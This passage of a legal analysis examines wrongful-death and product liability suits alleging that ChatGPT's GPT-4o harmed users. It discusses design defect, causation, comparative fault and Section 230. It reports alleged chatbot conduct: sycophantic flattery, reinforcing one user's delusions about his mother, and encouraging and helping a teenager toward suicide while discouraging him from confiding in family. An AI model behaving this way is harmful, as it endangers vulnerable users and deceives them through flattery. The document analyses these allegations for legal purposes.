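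OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen sycophancy or emotional reliance. Researchers had measured sycophancy in language models by 2023, and OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o discussed the possibility that users would come to rely on the model emotionally. A severe delusion in someone with no psychiatric history was less predictable. The standard notice under ChatGPT's message box that it can make mistakes warns users about factual errors, but not about the risk of a chatbot agreeing with them for months.

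Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists failure to warn as both a strict liability claim and a negligence claim. The two differ only slightly, but a maker that knew of a risk and reasonably thought it too small to mention could win on negligence and still lose on strict liability.

The Raines also allege negligent design, and on this claim they carry the burden of proof throughout. They must also prove a defect, a requirement the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed on 3 August 2026.

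That ruling came from another coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The plaintiffs had taken TDF, an HIV drug made by Gilead, and said it had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but argued that Gilead had delayed a safer drug, TAF, to protect its profits, which Gilead denied. A lower appellate court had let them sue for negligence. Justice Groban reversed that decision in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). He expressed "substantial doubt" that California law recognizes such a duty, but did not rule it out for every case. He rejected this claim on narrower grounds, because Gilead could not have known from early trials that TAF was safer. The first human trial had lasted two weeks and involved 30 people.

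The ChatGPT plaintiffs are in a better position because they allege that GPT-4o was defective. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) also notes that the court relied heavily on TAF's lack of large trials and regulatory approval. OpenAI can change ChatGPT without a regulator's approval and has done so within days.

*Gilead* still matters for the families' fallback, a general negligence claim like the one Judge Kuhl allowed in the *Social Media Cases*. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can now cite *Gilead* to argue that even general negligence requires a defect. That argument is much weaker if ChatGPT is a service, because *Gilead* concerns makers of products. Classifying ChatGPT as a service, as OpenAI prefers, would therefore defeat the strict liability claims but could make the negligence claim easier to prove.

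### The missing line of code

In the National Law Review, Ganesh asks whether any of these tests can work for a language model, whose answers have no direct link to "specific, pinpointable programming".

OpenAI could raise a serious objection, that the plaintiffs have found some harmful answers but not a defective design, and that any program able to write freely will sometimes write something harmful. Barker could point to missing outriggers, and Soule to a bracket. GPT-4o instead has an enormous set of numbers that training adjusted together. Nobody chose any of them for its effect on a suicidal teenager, and an engineer cannot stop the flattery by removing one. ChatGPT also chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply one time and a dangerous reply the next. Retraining the model to fix one fault may introduce another, so the proposed alternative is a different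 model, whose faults nobody knows until they test it.

However, plaintiffs have never had to explain every mechanical detail of a failure. Tobriner noted that they can often use circumstantial evidence when the accident makes it impossible to identify the specific defect. In a 1974 case about a vehicle that plunged into a canyon, neither the driver nor the passenger could remember the accident, and the passenger won partly because of expert tests on the gearbox metal.

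Experts could test a language model's design by giving two versions the same set of conversations and counting the harmful replies. The replies vary randomly, but a large enough sample can still reveal a difference, just as rolling a die many times can show whether it is loaded. Suppose one version gave 20 harmful replies in 1,000 conversations and the other gave 5. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such tests. With only 100 conversations each, the same rates would produce an average of 2 harmful replies from one version and 0.5 from the other, too few to prove much.

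OpenAI already uses this method. It advertised GPT-5 partly on its lower rate of sycophantic replies, so it would struggle to persuade a jury that such rates can't show that one design is worse than another.

The design would be the choices OpenAI made, such as which ratings to train on, what instructions to give the model and what software to put around it. Some of the alleged defects concern that software rather than the model. Programmers write age checks and automatic stops in ordinary code, so the objection does not apply to these safeguards, which also suit the feature-by-feature approach that Chambers describes.

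The plaintiffs do have to name those choices. Tobriner's remark about circumstantial evidence concerned the consumer-expectations test, which *Soule* later narrowed. When the trial judge in *Harcourt* asked which feature of the car was unsafe, the plaintiff's lawyer essentially answered that a toddler had been able to drive it. The judge called such answers "broad and sweeping statements". The claim "ChatGPT encouraged my son" would be open to the same criticism. Plaintiffs could avoid it by alleging that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings and let conversations continue after detecting self-harm.

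People also have to agree on what counts as a harmful reply. In 2025, OpenAI had clinicians grade its models' answers to people in distress, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A lower average rate of harmful replies also cannot show that a particular user would have received a different answer, which is a question of causation. These problems make a claim harder to prove, but they don't prevent the law from applying. Defence lawyers seem to take a similar view. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* tells AI companies that "causation and proof remain central".

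### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that over some period ChatGPT has 1,000,000 conversations with people in crisis and 50 million ordinary ones. The existing design gives a harmful reply in 2% of the crisis conversations, or 20,000. The plaintiffs propose a safeguard that detects a crisis and interrupts the conversation, which cuts the rate to 0.5%, or 5,000. It also wrongly interrupts 3% of the ordinary conversations:

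Harmful replies avoided: 20,000 − 5,000 = 15,000

Wrong interruptions: 3% × 50,000,000 = 1,500,000

Interruptions per harmful reply avoided: 1,500,000 ÷ 15,000 = 100

The safeguard wrongly interrupts only 3 in 100 ordinary conversations, but ordinary conversations are 50 times as common as crisis conversations. If engineers reduced the false alarm rate to 0.3%, the number of ordinary conversations interrupted for each harmful reply avoided would fall to 10.

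Whether 100 is too many depends on what an interruption involves. A user can close a box with a helpline number in a few seconds. Ending the conversation of a novelist who is writing a death scene is a bigger nuisance, and alerting the police to it would be far worse. Jurors would also ask what a harmful reply leads to. If one in 1,000 harmful replies contributes to a serious injury, the safeguard prevents 15 injuries, with 100,000 interruptions for each. I expect many jurors would accept that many interruptions if each were a box on the screen, but not if each were a visit from the police.

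The safeguard might also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. If cutting people off made matters worse in 1% of the crisis conversations, it would harm 10,000 people while preventing 15,000 harmful replies. Tobriner discussed a similar problem with a car's fuel tank. Moving the tank might prevent one kind of explosion but create a greater risk in more common accidents.

In a real trial, OpenAI would have to supply most of these numbers. If it had never measured how often a safeguard would wrongly interrupt people, it could not easily prove that those interruptions outweighed the safeguard's benefit.

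### The safer designs on offer

The plaintiffs' boldest proposal is that ChatGPT should end conversations about self-harm. This is technically feasible, since in August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. But Anthropic told them not to do so when a user might be at risk of self-harm, which supports OpenAI's argument that cutting off a suicidal person is dangerous. A narrower version would be easier to defend. ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so it could stop a very long conversation and offer a new one along with crisis resources. OpenAI added reminders to take a break in August 2025, but users can dismiss them.

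Referring dangerous conversations to a human would provide the handover that Zane Shamblin's parents say never happened, but it would be difficult at scale. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million or so people a week implied by OpenAI's estimate, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. A stricter trigger for referral would require far fewer reviewers, and OpenAI already has people review some alerts about teenagers before it contacts their parents. It has not published figures on how many dangerous conversations those reviewers catch or miss.

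Those alerts are part of the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's can also set quiet hours and turn off ChatGPT's memory. The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler soon found that he could get around the controls in minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The controls also depend on parents knowing that their child's use needs controlling, and Adam Raine's parents say they thought he was using ChatGPT mainly for schoolwork. The controls would not have helped Irwin or Stein-Erik Soelberg, who were both adults.

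Age prediction needs no action from parents. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026. The software estimates from an account's behaviour whether the user is under 18, applies stricter settings if so, and lets adults who were misjudged prove their age. It can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors, and a jury would need both error rates. Discovery could show how it classified Mathias Habib, who was 15 when he died in April 2026. Character.AI chose a blunter design in November 2025 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. That showed a chatbot company can operate without offering such chats to minors, but it also excluded teenagers who used them harmlessly.

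The best evidence for a safer design comes from OpenAI's later models. In October 2025 the company said that clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On an automated test of difficult conversations, the update behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the GPT-5 released in August. The update kept most of what people use ChatGPT for, so it is a better alternative design for the plaintiffs to propose than a chatbot that ends the conversation. It still failed in about one in eleven of the test conversations, and Habib died six months after OpenAI reported these results.

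OpenAI can reply that a model it finished in October was not available to Adam Raine in April, but the method it used to improve that model may have been available earlier. OpenAI asked more than 170 clinicians what good answers look like and trained the model towards them, and it could have consulted clinicians in 2024. Its engineers may have needed newer techniques to make the training work, and their records could show whether they did.

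### Using later improvements as evidence

Jurors may not hear about all these changes. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using evidence of safety measures taken after an event to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. The legislature feared that people would hesitate to repair a broken step if the repair could count against them in court.

The rule that excludes evidence of later safety improvements does not apply to strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a passenger was injured in a canyon accident in a Scout, a vehicle with an aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer switched to malleable iron three years later, and the passenger's lawyers told the jury so. The court upheld the $700,000 verdict. Justice Mosk thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to avoid having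 an improvement used as evidence against it. The court also allowed evidence about failed gearboxes in two other Scouts because those gearboxes were made of the same metal. The ChatGPT plaintiffs could use this second ruling to introduce other users' conversations with the same version of GPT-4o.

Justice Clark dissented, noting that companies change products to save money or increase sales as well as to make them safer. His point applies to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which the company explained by saying that few people still chose the model. A jury might still take the removal as an admission that the model was defective. The October 2025 update is better evidence because OpenAI said it was meant to give safer answers to people in distress.

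Most of the plaintiffs claim both strict liability and negligence, so Schulman may have to tell jurors to consider GPT-5 when they decide whether GPT-4o was defective but ignore it when they decide whether OpenAI was careless. Jurors may find that hard. If he dismisses the strict liability claims because ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs will lose their main way to introduce this evidence, although Mosk noted that some courts have admitted evidence of later repairs in negligence cases to show that an improvement was feasible.

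The date of each injury also matters, because section 1151 covers only measures taken afterwards. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update after Adam Raine's death but before Irwin's stay in hospital, so Irwin's lawyers can use the withdrawal to prove negligence, but the Raines' lawyers may not be able to. OpenAI's 2025 safeguards all came before Habib's death, so his family can use them as evidence of what the company already knew and had done.

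Federal courts, by contrast, generally bar evidence of later improvements as proof of a design defect as well as negligence. A state jury considering the killing of Suzanne Adams could therefore hear about the October 2025 update, while a federal jury considering her son's suicide might not.

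## Whether the design caused the harm

OpenAI is liable for a defective design only if the design caused the injury. According to eDiscovery Today's summary, Ganesh is concerned about the difficulty of "proving that a particular output resulted from a specific design flaw". The plaintiffs also have to show that the output caused a death or a breakdown.

In mass torts, lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause a certain harm in anyone, from specific causation, which is whether it caused that harm in the plaintiff. Smoking can cause lung cancer, for example, but a particular smoker's cancer may have come from asbestos. In the petition to the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs' lawyers treat the general question as settled, writing that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". They also attribute "AI-related delusional disorder", which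 is not an established diagnosis, to all five users who had died. But the parents of one of the five, Adam Raine, mainly allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him to harm himself.

### The substantial-factor test

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, defines this as something that, in a reasonable person's view, helped bring the harm about. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the conduct does not have to be the sole cause. The plaintiff must show that the conduct was more likely than not such a factor. Under the Council's companion instruction for negligence cases, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant cannot escape responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor.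 ChatGPT could therefore be a substantial factor in a death even if its part was small compared with that of an illness or a family crisis.

However, conduct is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. In *Soule*, General Motors had evidence that the collision would have broken Terri Soule's ankles even if her Camaro had been well designed. The California Supreme Court held that the judge should have told the jury how that would affect her claim. In a design case against OpenAI, the jury would have to compare GPT-4o with a version that lacked the alleged defect, rather than with a world without ChatGPT.

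The families can argue that ChatGPT made a healthy person delusional or suicidal, or that it helped someone who was already suicidal and kept them from getting help. The second argument needs less scientific evidence, but OpenAI can reply that the person would have died anyway. Richard Seiden's 1978 study *Where Are They Now?* gives some reason to doubt that reply. It traced 515 people who had been stopped from taking their lives at the Golden Gate Bridge and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Physically stopping someone is a much stronger intervention than a chatbot's refusal to help, so the figure does not show how many people a safer ChatGPT would save.

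### When suicide breaks the chain of causation

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability for harm they helped cause. Courts once treated every suicide as a superseding cause. The California Court of Appeal changed that rule in *Tate v. Canonica* in 1960. Justin Tate's widow and children said that the defendants' threats and accusations had driven him to suicide. Justice Duniway thought the old rule reflected a time when English law punished suicide as a crime, which California never had.

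Duniway made liability depend on the defendant's intent. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in a suicide, even if the person who died could have chosen otherwise. A negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The person who died may have known what they were doing, as long as they could not have decided against it. Duniway cited an earlier case in which the court treated a firefighter's injury as the cause of his death. The firefighter had broken his back on duty, become insane from the pain and killed himself less than three months later.

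The rule for intended harm probably won't help the ChatGPT plaintiffs much. They say OpenAI wanted users to depend on ChatGPT, which is different from wanting them to suffer. Four of the first eight complaints also rely on section 401 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. To prove a violation, the plaintiffs would have to show that someone acted deliberately, and a language model's reply does not reveal what anyone at OpenAI intended.

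The rule for negligence is also difficult for the families to meet, because OpenAI can present months of planning as evidence of a choice. The families can answer that a person may behave rationally most of the time and still act on an irrational impulse, a point Duniway took from an earlier case. They would need psychiatric evidence about the final hours, which the chat logs may help provide.

*Tate* left open whether a negligent defendant is liable for a suicide that was voluntary but foreseeable. Foreseeability may be the plaintiffs' best argument, because someone else's foreseeable act usually does not excuse the original wrongdoer. OpenAI had written rules about self-harm, and its systems had flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats, according to Fortune (2025). Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide may not assert* (2026) describes a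 2021 appellate decision that also helps the plaintiffs, in which a drug treatment centre lost its superseding-cause defence after a patient wrote that he would be suicidal if he left. But the centre had accepted responsibility for the patient's care, and OpenAI will deny that it accepted responsibility for Adam's.

OpenAI could raise these points in a demurrer. The Tates' negligence claim failed at that stage because they had not alleged an uncontrollable impulse, although the court let them rewrite it. *Tate* did not involve a product, so Judge Schulman may also have to decide whether its limits apply to strict liability.

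### What Nally would mean for a chatbot

The plaintiffs' negligence claims also require a duty of care, and the most difficult precedent for them is the California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old whom pastors at the church had counselled, died by suicide in 1979. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to make such referrals, even if they can foresee a suicide. California had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only in special relationships, such as that between a hospital and a patient in its care. Chief Justice Lucas feared that a wider duty would discourage people from offering help and suicidal people from seeking it.

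OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to the pastors, since it offers conversation without a licence and has no control over the user's surroundings. The comparison most weakens the families' claim that ChatGPT should have alerted someone, because that would require more of a chatbot than California required of a psychiatrist. Lucas endorsed an earlier decision that a psychiatrist need not tell others about an outpatient's suicidal tendencies.

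The comparison with *Nally* is weaker where ChatGPT allegedly made things worse. The evidence in that case did not show that the pastors had encouraged the suicide, and they had urged Nally to keep seeing doctors. The Raines say that ChatGPT helped Adam end his life and discouraged him from confiding in his family. People generally have a duty not to cause harm through carelessness, even to people with whom they have no special relationship.

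Lucas also wanted to protect "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", but OpenAI runs a business. In a footnote, he left open the liability of counsellors who "hold themselves out as professionals". OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a licensed therapist, so the plaintiffs would have to argue that the chatbot's behaviour gave users that impression.

Justice Kaufman disagreed about duty. He thought the pastors had to advise a suicidal person to seek medical care, but that they had done so and had not contributed significantly to the death. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT met even this standard by repeatedly telling Adam to seek help. That argument would answer a claim that ChatGPT failed to refer him to care, but not a claim that it also helped him end his life.

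Strict liability does not depend on a duty of care, so *Nally* would matter most if Schulman classed ChatGPT as a service. The families could then argue that ChatGPT was an incompetent counsellor, but the more they liken it to an unlicensed counsellor, the more *Nally* applies.

Suzanne Adams's estate can cite a different precedent, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), under which a therapist who knows that a patient is likely to injure an identifiable person must take reasonable care to prevent the injury. The estate would have to persuade a court to extend that duty to a chatbot company. It would also have to show that the danger to Adams was apparent, and her son's public chats do not establish that.

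### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said Adam's full chat history showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says ChatGPT urged him to seek help in 100 or more messages, directing him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

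If Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, the Raines will struggle to prove that it caused them. But he might not have died in April 2025 without its alleged help. California law also lets people recover damages when a defendant makes an existing condition worse. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he wins, the jury will have to separate the harm ChatGPT added from the harm his illness would have caused anyway.

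The number of referrals to help is hard to interpret without the surrounding messages. Fortune reports that the Raines' side counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. A message urging him to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so both sides could include the same sentence in their totals. ChatGPT's higher count therefore doesn't show on its own that it kept returning to the subject.

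The terms of use are OpenAI's weakest defence. Teenagers often ignore such terms, and a maker generally remains responsible for misuse it could foresee. Evidence that a user deliberately tried to get around a safeguard would help OpenAI more, depending on how much effort it took.

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored the worst facts. In Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, he says the company has no explanation for a "pep talk" that ChatGPT gave Adam in his last hours. Those hours matter most for causation because they left little time for anything else to intervene between the message and the death.

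### How a jury would divide the damages

If several people are at fault, California reduces or divides damages according to each one's share of the fault. In *Daly*, the state's Supreme Court applied this system, called comparative fault, to strict liability as well as negligence. A family can collect the whole recoverable amount for economic losses, such as lost financial support, from any one defendant. For losses such as grief and lost companionship, each defendant generally pays only its own share.

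Suppose a jury values a family's losses at $10 million, of which $2 million is economic. It assigns 60% of the fault to OpenAI, 30% to the person who died and 10% to another company. OpenAI could have to pay:

Economic losses: 70% × $2 million = $1.4 million

Other losses: 60% × $8 million = $4.8 million

Total: $6.2 million

A jury would judge a 16-year-old against a reasonably careful child of the same age, which would probably lower his share of the fault. Duniway also thought it "anomalous" to blame someone for an involuntary act that the defendant had caused. A family might therefore avoid any reduction in damages if it proves an uncontrollable impulse, but might not if it wins by showing that the suicide was voluntary but foreseeable. Adams did nothing to cause her own death, but a jury could assign much of the fault to her son, which would reduce what OpenAI owes for her family's grief.

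### What the studies show

OpenAI's own figures show how many people might be at risk. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning. These groups may overlap.

These counts cannot show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. People may also turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress. OpenAI could have counted the same number of troubled users whether ChatGPT made their distress worse, eased it or had no effect. The figures are better evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk.

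A randomized trial can show cause only for what the researchers assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI studied 981 adults who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Daily use was not assigned, but people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

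But the participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so that result has the same weakness as OpenAI's counts. It doesn't show whether loneliness led to heavy use or resulted from it. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot or used a less flattering model. It was also far too small to study suicide. At the US rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a group of 981 people would average about 0.01 suicides in four weeks.

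Psychiatrists have begun to publish individual cases. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had told her she wasn't crazy. But she had slept very little and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The case makes it plausible that a chatbot can worsen a delusion, but it cannot show how much the chatbot contributed.

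A larger Danish study has a similar limit. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians may not have asked about chatbots or written down the answer. Some of the 38 might have become just as ill without using a chatbot.

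Surveys of the general population cover more people but measure less. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey could not establish whether the AI use or the depression came first.

Fortune (2025) describes a study in which Ryan McBain and his co-authors asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions but were less consistent on slightly more indirect ones. This kind of test can link a chatbot's design to its replies but cannot show whether a reply caused an injury.

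This research and the earlier experiments on sycophancy make the plaintiffs' theory plausible, more so for delusion than for suicide. Flattery can strengthen a false belief, and doctors have seen patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. None of these studies measures how much a flattering design raises the rate of psychosis or suicide.

To measure the design's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people using different versions of ChatGPT. They could do this when a safety update reaches some users before others. If the versions were equally safe, the US suicide rate implies about 140 suicides per year in each group of a million users. A difference of 210 to 140 would be hard to explain by chance. OpenAI knows which version each user had, but researchers would also need medical or death records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

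### From a rate to one plaintiff

Even a good study would produce a rate for a group, while the jury has to decide about one person. The invented crisis safeguard from the discussion of design defects shows how to get from one to the other. It cut the number of harmful replies from 20,000 to 5,000. If it only removes harmful replies and creates no new ones, the chance that it would have spared a given recipient is:

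15,000 ÷ 20,000 = 75%

If nothing suggests that the plaintiff's conversation was unusual, the safeguard would have had a 75% chance of preventing the reply, which is above the 50% that the plaintiff needs to exceed. But if the person would have had a 60% chance of surviving without the reply, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the death is 75% × 60%, or 45%, and the plaintiff would lose.

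Jurors will rarely have such neat numbers, and they don't need them, because they can use common sense and the details of the case. If a user wrote that ChatGPT's last message had convinced them, that would matter more than an average. So would a message showing that the user had decided before opening the app.

### How a judge screens the experts

The jury may never hear some of this evidence, because California judges screen expert opinions first. The California Supreme Court (2012) set out the test in *Sargon v. University of Southern California*, a dispute over a failed clinical study of a dental implant. An expert for Sargon, the small company that made the implant, estimated its lost profits by comparing it with the industry's largest firms. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

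Under *Sargon*, a judge should exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative, relies on material that experts in the field could not reasonably use, or rests on reasoning that the material does not support. The judge should not choose between competent experts or settle a scientific controversy. An expert who inferred from OpenAI's count of distressed users that ChatGPT had caused their distress would probably fail this test, while one who combined experiments, clinical cases and a plaintiff's full chat history would have a better chance.

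The *Social Media Cases* are encouraging for the ChatGPT plaintiffs. In September 2025 the social media companies asked the Los Angeles Superior Court to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. Judge Kuhl found the experts' methods reliable and allowed 10 of the 11 to testify (Bronstad, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2025). She barred them from discussing the companies' intentions (Bloomberg Law, *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, 2025). But those experts could draw on many more years of research than experts on chatbots can.

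Kuhl has also let the companies present evidence of other possible causes of a plaintiff's condition, including sexual assault (*Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial*, Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI could seek similar evidence about its users' lives. *Deposition Sinks Social Media Bellwether Case, Judge Told* (Clough, 2026) reports that the companies in the federal social media litigation argued that one plaintiff had defeated his own case by admitting under oath that the platforms' features had not harmed him. OpenAI cannot question users who have died, so both sides will rely more on what those users wrote.

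*Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), a California Court of Appeal decision from San Francisco, is less encouraging for the ChatGPT plaintiffs. Patients said that a diabetes drug had caused heart failure. Their expert relied mainly on one trial of 16,492 people, in which 3.5% of those taking the drug went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8% of those taking a placebo. The researchers who ran the trial had warned that the result might be a false positive, and later studies did not find the same effect. The trial judge excluded the expert, refused to let the patients find another and ended all the coordinated cases without a trial. The Court of Appeal upheld those decisions.

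Even if the drug had caused the whole difference, it would have accounted for only 0.7 of every 3.5 hospital admissions, or 20%. Statistics alone can show that a drug more likely than not caused a patient's harm only if the drug more than doubles the risk. If the increase is smaller, the patient needs other evidence about their own case to prove causation.

The judge in *Onglyza* ordered the parties to address general causation first. The appellate district that decided *Onglyza* will also review Schulman's rulings, and he could set the same order. The plaintiffs would then have to defend their experts before getting most of the discovery they want from OpenAI. If the experts failed, many of the cases could end before a jury heard about any user's conversations.

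## Whether Section 230 or the First Amendment blocks the claims

Plaintiffs who prove a defect and causation will still lose if either of OpenAI's two federal defences, Section 230 and the First Amendment, blocks their claims. Since 1964, the US Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment limits damages for speech in private lawsuits as well as criminal penalties.

### The test from Barnes v. Yahoo

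Federal courts in California usually begin with the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her contact details at work, and strangers began to turn up there. A Yahoo executive promised to deal with the profiles, but about two months later they were still online. Under the test from her case, Section 230 protects a defendant only if all of these are true:

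- The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service".
- The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
- Another "information content provider" supplied that information.

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that helped create the information therefore can't escape liability by pointing out that someone else also helped.

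Barnes lost her claim that Yahoo had been careless about taking the profiles down. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Panel* (2009) explains, the court reasoned that "removing content is something publishers do", so the claim treated Yahoo as a publisher of her ex-boyfriend's posts. Her claim that Yahoo broke its promise survived because that duty came from the promise.

### The design exception in Lemmon v. Snap

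Twelve years later the same court applied the test to an alleged design defect. In May 2017 a car carrying three young men in Wisconsin reached 123 miles an hour, left the road and hit a tree, killing all of them. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which printed the user's speed on a photograph. Snapchat also gave users trophies without explaining how to earn them, and many suspected that a photograph taken at 100 miles an hour would earn one. Two of the families sued Snap for negligent design.

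In the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), Judge Kim Wardlaw held that Section 230 did not protect Snap. The families blamed Snap for the filter and the rewards it had designed, and Snap could have made both safer without changing anything its users posted. But Wardlaw added in a footnote that the families could not blame Snap for showing the young men other people's pictures of speeding.

That footnote supports a narrow reading of the case. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Goldman (2021) thought Section 230 probably still applied whenever a design defect produces third-party content, which he said would cover most lawsuits. Meta made a similar argument in June 2026, when it asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn the March verdict against it. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, the company said the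 plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. OpenAI would find that argument hard to make because its own model wrote the replies the plaintiffs complain about.

### Applying the test to ChatGPT

ChatGPT is almost certainly an interactive computer service, since the statute covers any service that lets multiple users reach a server. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe suggests that companies may have trouble meeting this definition if courts classify their chatbots as products. *Lemmon* suggests otherwise, because Wardlaw treated Snap as the manufacturer of a product even though both sides accepted that it ran an interactive computer service.

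Whether a claim treats OpenAI as a publisher depends on what the plaintiffs say it should have done. OpenAI could add an age check, a limit on session length or a handover to a human without editing ChatGPT's replies, just as Snap could have removed its filter. But OpenAI could only have prevented the alleged flattery and help with self-harm by changing what ChatGPT wrote, so a judge might well see those claims as being about published information.

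OpenAI would then have to show that somebody else supplied the information, which is the weakest part of its defence. On the morning Zane Shamblin died, ChatGPT sent him a message calling him "brother" and praising him, according to his parents' suit, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes. Nobody else wrote that message. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that a chatbot is itself the content provider, according to Brown in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI*.

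### The best argument for immunity

A defence lawyer could answer that ChatGPT contributes very little of its own, because it learned to write from text by millions of other people and the user's messages steer every reply. The definitions in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) also cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and "organize, reorganize, or translate" it, so Congress expected protected services to do more than store files. A search engine does these things when it shows an extract from a web page, and on this view a language model does them with much smaller pieces of text.

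Courts have protected software that selects other people's content in complicated ways. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites a 2019 decision that Section 230 covered Facebook's algorithms even when they suggested content from Hamas. OpenAI could also argue that its users supply much of the harmful material. Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, brought his suspicions about his mother's printer to ChatGPT. According to Reason, Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". Reason also quotes the law professor Jess Miers, who finds it hard to justify making the company liable for what users obtain by deliberately getting around reasonable safeguards.

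The argument about training data fails because a digest contains something from its source text. ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that the printer was a surveillance device and that his mother knew. No web page contained that claim for the model to reorganize. Columnists also learn to write by reading other people's words, but their newspaper is still responsible for their columns. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a related point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that a program that writes poetry goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content. His remark was not a ruling, but it can show how he reads the statute.

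Miers's point about users has more merit on fairness grounds, but it does not satisfy the statute, because OpenAI is also a content provider if it is responsible "in part" for creating a reply. The point is more relevant to causation and shared fault, where a jury can reduce what OpenAI pays if a user worked hard to defeat a safeguard.

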